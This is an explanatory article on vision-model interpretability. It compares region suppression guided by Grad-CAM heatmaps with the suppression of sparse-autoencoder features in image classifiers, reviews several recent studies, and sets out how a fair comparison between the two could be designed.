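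CaFE estimates which image patches a feature depends on, so Han and colleagues tested those estimates by intervention. They started from a blank image and added patches of the original photo, beginning with those that CaFE ranked highest. The feature's activation recovered faster in this order than when they began with the patches where the feature was most active, and this held across layers. As in other insertion tests, the blank background is an unusual input, but they used the same background for both rankings.

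Most features seem to be active near the patches that drive them. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found few exceptions before layer 9, but about 14% at layer 22. For those exceptions, location affects the suppression test as well as the label. Suppressing the "despair" feature only in the patches that show the pills would miss the floor patch where it is strongest, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

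## Region suppression and feature suppression compared

Advocates of sparse autoencoders often present feature suppression as a way to run experiments that heatmaps don't provide. Stevens and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM suggests a hypothesis but offers no natural way to test it, and Flovik lists Grad-CAM as "correlational, not causal" in a table of methods.

The objection holds if the hypothesis is about which property the classifier uses, but not if it is about where the evidence lies. Covering a jay's wing tests whether the evidence for "blue jay" is there, but not whether that evidence is the wing's colour. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) describes finding the influential pixels as a vital step that still doesn't reveal which visual concepts they represent.

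Feature suppression has the opposite limitation. Turning down "blue feathers" in every patch tests a property but doesn't show where in the photo it mattered. The feature's name also comes from looking at photos in which it is active, which, like looking at a heatmap, is not an experiment.

### Both interventions on one aircraft classifier

Sharma ran both kinds of suppression on his classifier of 70 aircraft families, a ConvNeXt-Tiny that classified 92.2% of its test photos correctly. He trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the vectors in the 7 × 7 cells of the last feature map. He then picked eight recognisable and varied features by hand from the 100 with the strongest peak activations. The eight included features for landing gear, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each of the eight, he used the 50 test patches where it was most active.

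The SAE chose the regions in this study, and Grad-CAM played no part. Sharma blurred the patch under the feature's most active cell, then the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and repeated both at a random place in the same photo. Inside the network, he set the feature to zero, first in the most active cell and then in all 49 cells, with a random feature as the control. The averages over the eight features were:

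| Intervention | Logit drop | Margin drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| One random patch blurred | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| 3 × 3 block blurred | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 block blurred | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Feature zeroed in one cell | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature zeroed in all cells | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random feature zeroed in all cells | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

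The drops for features are relative to the SAE's unedited copy of the activations, so they don't include damage from imperfect copying.

The blurring results are good evidence that the chosen regions matter more than random ones. Sharma takes the much larger effect of the 3 × 3 blocks as a sign that the evidence extends beyond a single patch. That is probably true, but the effect of random regions also grew about thirteenfold with blocks, although a block has at most nine times the area of a patch. The ratio of the chosen regions' effect to the random regions' effect therefore fell from 6.0 for single patches to 4.2 for blocks.

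The random blocks were also a fairly weak control. Sharma cropped each photo to a box around the aircraft, but the box still contains a lot of sky and runway, while the chosen patches mostly lie on the aircraft. Random blocks restricted to the aircraft would be a stricter control. The blocks and patches may also differ in size, since a block at the edge of the photo loses the part that falls outside.

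Individual features gave stranger results than the averages. One feature responds mainly to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that house the flap mechanism. Blurring its blocks lowered the logit by 5.846, the largest drop for any feature, and flipped 54% of predictions. Zeroing the feature everywhere lowered the logit by 0.012, the smallest drop. The biplane feature showed nearly the reverse, with the smallest drop from blurring (2.691) and the third-largest from zeroing (0.121). After subtracting the controls, the correlation between the eight features' rankings by each effect is zero. Eight features are too few for a precise estimate, but these results don't suggest that a region's importance predicts the importance of the feature used to select it.

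### Why the blur has the larger effect

Blurring a block lowered the logit 46 times as much as zeroing the feature everywhere. The two interventions remove very different amounts, so this difference does not show that regions are the better explanation. The blur degrades every feature in up to nine of the 49 cells, affects neighbouring cells whose receptive fields reach into the block, and leaves an unnatural smear. Zeroing a feature removes only one of 8,192 directions.

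Sharma's measurements also indicate that little of the blur's effect passed through the chosen feature. Blurring the block lowered the feature's activation in the central cell by 1.578 on average. Zeroing the feature there must lower the activation by at least that much, since it can't be negative, but this lowered the logit by only 0.007. Nearly all the evidence in the region must have reached the logit through other features, or through the same feature in other cells. The other cells can't account for much, because zeroing the feature in all of them lowered the logit by only 0.098.

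Later layers are unlikely to cause the small effect by compensating, because only pooling, a normalisation step and a weighted sum come after the last feature map, where the SAE sits. Sharma's explanation is that recognising an aircraft depends on many visual cues, and each feature captures only part of the evidence.

The choice of features probably contributed as well. Sharma picked features that people could recognise, not the ones that contributed most to the class's logit. A feature can be strongly active and easy to name while the final layer gives it little weight. The random control is of limited use here because he doesn't say whether the random features were active in those photos. If they were mostly zero already, a drop of 0.098, against 0.000 for the random features, shows little more than that removing an active feature has some effect.

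The effect of suppressing features also depends on how the SAE divides up the activations. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise actions from SAE features, then zeroed the features with the largest weights and ran the same probe again. With a standard SAE, zeroing the top 50 features lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random ones left it at 19.2%. With an SAE trained to keep the same features active across consecutive frames, zeroing just ten features cut accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%.

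The two probes started with nearly the same accuracy, so the large difference comes mostly from how each SAE divides the information among its features. (Some damage was inevitable, because the researchers ranked features by the probe's own weights.) Sharma's SAE reproduced 99.78% of the variance in the activations, but he doesn't report how many features it used for a typical cell. If it used hundreds, no single feature could have had much effect.

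### Reading the four possible outcomes

Suppose an experimenter suppresses a region and a feature in the same photos, and counts an effect only if it clearly exceeds the matched random controls. There are four possible results:

| | Feature has an effect | Feature has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Region has an effect** | The feature may carry the region's evidence, or the two may matter separately | Other features carry the region's evidence, or the fill caused the drop |
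| **Region has no effect** | The feature draws on several places, or the fill left the property behind | The network uses neither, or each has a backup |

Two effects are easy to over-interpret. Covering a jay's wing and suppressing "blue feathers" might both lower the logit, but the feature could be working mainly through the head and tail, while the wing matters for its shape. Suppressing the feature only inside the wing separates these cases. With a pooled linear head and an SAE on the last feature map, the arithmetic is simple. Let $s_{ik}$ be what feature $k$ adds to the logit from cell $i$. Ignoring the SAE's error and constant terms, the drops are

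$$D_{\text{region}}=\sum_{i\in R}\sum_k s_{ik},\qquad D_{\text{feature}}=\sum_i s_{ik^*},\qquad D_{\text{both}}=\sum_{i\in R}s_{ik^*},$$

where $R$ is the region and $k^*$ the chosen feature. $D_{\text{both}}$ is the drop from suppressing the feature only inside the region. If the three drops are 4.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the feature carries a quarter of the region's evidence, and two thirds of the feature's effect comes from the region. These shares are harder to interpret when some contributions are negative, since the parts can then exceed the whole.

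Sharma found that suppressing regions had an effect, but suppressing features had almost none. One would have to suppress groups of related features, as he also recommends, before concluding that the network ignores landing gear or windows.

Feature suppression is most useful when suppressing a feature changes the classifier's output but suppressing a region does not. In the earlier example of two dogs, suppressing a "dog" feature everywhere would remove the evidence from both at once. The experimenter should first check the fill used to suppress the region, though, since a blur can leave a wing's colour behind.

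If neither intervention has an effect, the network may still use the wing or its colour, because it could rely on the tail when the wing is covered and on the crest when the blue is suppressed. Suppressing the colour feature throughout the photo while also covering the wing, and preferably the crest, would help to rule this out.

### Using a region to choose channels

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) links the two approaches by choosing channels according to a region. The method turns each channel of the last feature map into a picture by passing the channel's activations backwards through the frozen network, using the network's gradients and rescaling the signal between stages. Shu trains only the scales and offsets, so that a weighted sum of the channels' pictures reproduces the original photo.

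The pictures for individual channels showed the whole scene rather than one part of an object. Shu then combined them using the classifier's weights for a class. Channels with positive weights and channels with negative weights both showed foreground and background, but adding the two groups largely cancelled the background. This held for four convolutional networks. If this finding is right, the channels behind a heatmap concentrated on the bird may still contain information about the branch. However, some of the shared scene may come from the method, since every channel's signal travels back through the same early layers.

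Shu used the combined picture as a heatmap and compared it with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on a ConvNeXt-Base. It beat the best of the three by about 13 percentage points on insertion and 25 on deletion for photos of birds, and by about 7 and 19 points for photos of pets. Its maps overlapped less with the birds' outlines than Grad-CAM's did (0.319 against 0.401), but this isn't a flaw if the network relies on only part of the bird. The main comparison doesn't include a random map, so it ranks the methods without showing how far each one exceeds chance.

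In the channel experiment, Shu used one photo of a Birman cat to measure what share of each channel's picture was concentrated on the tail. Shu then ranked the channels by that share and removed them in order while the network classified every Birman photo in the test set. After 70% of the channels were gone, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the tail-heavy channels were removed first, 0.88 if they were removed last, and 0.83 with random orders.

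A ranking from one photo works on others, but the experiment doesn't establish that the network uses the tail. Shu never covered the tail, and tail-heavy channels may matter for another reason, such as being more active on cats in general. Comparing them with control channels of similar activity, or blurring the tail to see whether the tail-heavy channels change most, would help test this. The network still gives the right class a probability of 0.83 without a random 70% of its channels, so it probably doesn't depend much on any single one.

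### SAE features as a correction to a heatmap

SAE features can also be used to draw a heatmap without suppressing them. In *Feature-Gradient Attribution*, Šula (2025) starts from TransMM, a heatmap method for vision transformers that combines attention with gradients. For each patch, he multiplies each SAE feature's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, then adds up the products. The total determines whether the patch becomes brighter or darker on the TransMM map.

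The corrected maps scored better on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet photos. For X-rays, Pixel Flipping, a deletion score for which lower is better, fell from 93.17 to 83.06. For ImageNet it fell only from 8.83 to 8.52, but Faithfulness Correlation, which compares heatmap values with the effect of altering the pixels, rose from 0.314 to 0.358. Šula also reports better results than with randomised controls. Pixel Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation both involve altering parts of the image, so the evidence that the SAE helps here relies on a form of region suppression.

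It is less clear that the individual features are responsible. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a later paper on the same method, includes a short derivation showing that the features drop out of the total:

$$\sum_k f_{k}\,(d_k\cdot g)=g\cdot\hat{x}$$

Here $f_k$ is a feature's activation in the patch, $d_k$ is its direction, $g$ is the gradient with respect to the patch's activation vector, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's copy of that vector without its constant term. The total is the gradient times the copy, so multiplying the gradient by the original vector would give the same number except for the SAE's error. The features help explain why a particular patch became darker, but better scores than TransMM don't show that the SAE has found the network's concepts.

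The examples in *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* also show why the corrected map needs to be tested with an intervention on the network. One feature responds to text and watermarks, and the correction often darkens the patches that contain them. The paper calls this text irrelevant to the classification, but the feature has strongly negative gradients, which means that increasing it would lower the class's logit. The text may therefore count against the class. Zeroing the feature in the network would show whether the logit rises.

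Another feature responds to red backgrounds, which the paper describes as "not causally related to class identity". A red background may have no bearing on whether an object is a bird or a car wheel, but a classifier can still rely on it. If a correction hides a background or watermark that the network uses, the map becomes less useful for finding faults.

### Editing one property of the photo

An experimenter can also test a property without looking inside the network. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use an image-editing model that follows written instructions. To test fur colour, they increase the strength of the instruction step by step, so that a light dog gradually becomes dark. They run the classifier on every version and calculate the average size of the change:

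$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left|\nabla_x F(I_x)\right|$$

$F$ is the classifier's output, $I_x$ is the photo with the property at level $x$, and $X$ is the set of levels. A permutation test checks whether the change is systematic by shuffling the outputs 10,000 times and counting how often a random order gives as large a value.

Gradual edits can reveal effects that a single edit would not. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier and a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The predicted age may rise for grey hair and fall again for white, because many young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would suggest that hair colour doesn't matter.

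The method was tested on three networks that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photos, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light dog changed the predictions of both biased networks but not of the ordinary one. Darkening the background changed none of the predictions. For this photo, the scores distinguished the networks less clearly than the predictions did, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The difference was larger when averaged over all the dark cats in the test set, with scores of 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

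Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with Grad-CAM on predicting whether an edit would change the classifier's answer. For Grad-CAM, they measured how much the heatmap changed between the original and edited photos. On the two biased networks, this measure was right 61% and 64% of the time, while their own score was right 84% and 82% of the time. The comparison favors their score because that score uses the classifier's outputs on the edited photos, and a change in those outputs is what they were trying to predict. They never suppressed the region that Grad-CAM highlighted, so the result isn't evidence against region suppression. They present their method as a complement to heatmaps rather than a replacement.

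Grad-CAM and the image editor work well together. If Grad-CAM highlights a jay's wing, an experimenter can ask the editor to turn the wing grey and compare the logit drop with that from a similar colour change elsewhere. This tests the wing's colour directly, which answers much of Stevens and colleagues' objection without an SAE. People can also check the edited photo to see whether the wing is still intact, which they can't do with an edited activation vector.

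The editor may change more than instructed, and Penzel and Denzler include examples of failed edits. They also acknowledge that someone has to name the property before the editor can change it. An SAE can suggest properties that nobody thought to test, which may be its main advantage over a photo editor.

### What a fair comparison would look like

No published study appears to have suppressed both Grad-CAM regions and SAE features in the same image classifier and compared the effects. Sharma comes close, but his regions came from the SAE rather than from Grad-CAM. Flovik's Grad-CAM map for the photo of a church and a golf ball was brightest over the church tower. The bright area moved to the ball after he suppressed the "church" feature, but he never covered the tower. The second map doesn't replace that test, because a Grad-CAM map for a new prediction should highlight the newly predicted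 object.

For a fair comparison, the experimenter should first choose the region and the features in the same way. Grad-CAM ranks cells by their estimated contribution to a class's logit, so the experimenter should rank features the same way, using activation times gradient summed over the photo. Choosing features because they are easy to name, as Sharma did, puts feature suppression at a disadvantage. The experimenter should name the features using one set of photos and run the test on another.

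The next problem is size. Equal area is a sensible rule for comparing two regions, but a feature has no area. The experimenter can instead measure how far each intervention moves the activations at the SAE's layer:

$$\|\Delta A\|=\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}\left(A^k_i-A'^k_i\right)^2}$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are the activations before and after the intervention, $i$ runs over cells and $k$ over channels. We can then enlarge the region a few cells at a time, enlarge the group of features one feature at a time, and plot the logit drop against this distance for each. Comparing the two curves at the same distance is much fairer than comparing a blurred block with one feature. Two changes of the same size can still remove different amounts of information, so the original, unmatched drops belong in the report as well.

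When suppressing a group of features, the experimenter should leave out any that lower the class's score. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, zeroing 100 features of the standard SAE lowered accuracy less than zeroing 50 did. The researchers attribute this to interactions between features with positive and negative weights.

Both methods also need matched random controls. Some of the random regions should lie on the object itself, and the random features should be suppressed in groups.

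The SAE should sit some way before the final layer, so that the rest of the network can respond to what is missing.

The most informative conditions combine the two interventions. In one, the experimenter suppresses a group of features only inside the highlighted region, and then only outside it. In another, the experimenter covers the region but restores the features to their values on the original photo. If the features carry the region's evidence, restoring them should bring much of the logit back. With invented numbers for the blue jay, the results might be:

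| Intervention | Logit drop | Average drop for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Region filled with the mean colour | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| "Blue" features suppressed everywhere | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| "Blue" features suppressed inside the region | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| "Blue" features suppressed outside the region | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Region filled, "blue" features restored | 3.3 | 5.1 |

The control in the last row fills the same region but restores other active features.

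Restoring the "blue" features recovers 2.3 of the 5.6 points, while restoring other features recovers 0.5, so about 1.8 points of the drop seem to be specific to the blue features. The rest could come from the wing's shape, features the SAE failed to separate, or the unnatural patch of colour. Suppressing the blue features outside the region also lowers the logit, which suggests that the network uses blue on the head or tail too. Neither the heatmap nor the two separate suppression tests would have given this breakdown.

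Han and colleagues found that a feature in a vision transformer can be active in different patches from the ones that activate it, so "inside the region" can refer to either set of patches. The experimenter should cover the patches that activate the feature, but suppress the feature where it is active.

If restoring the "blue" features recovered no more of the logit than restoring random features, the SAE would have provided a plausible label for the highlighted wing but no evidence about why the wing affects the logit.
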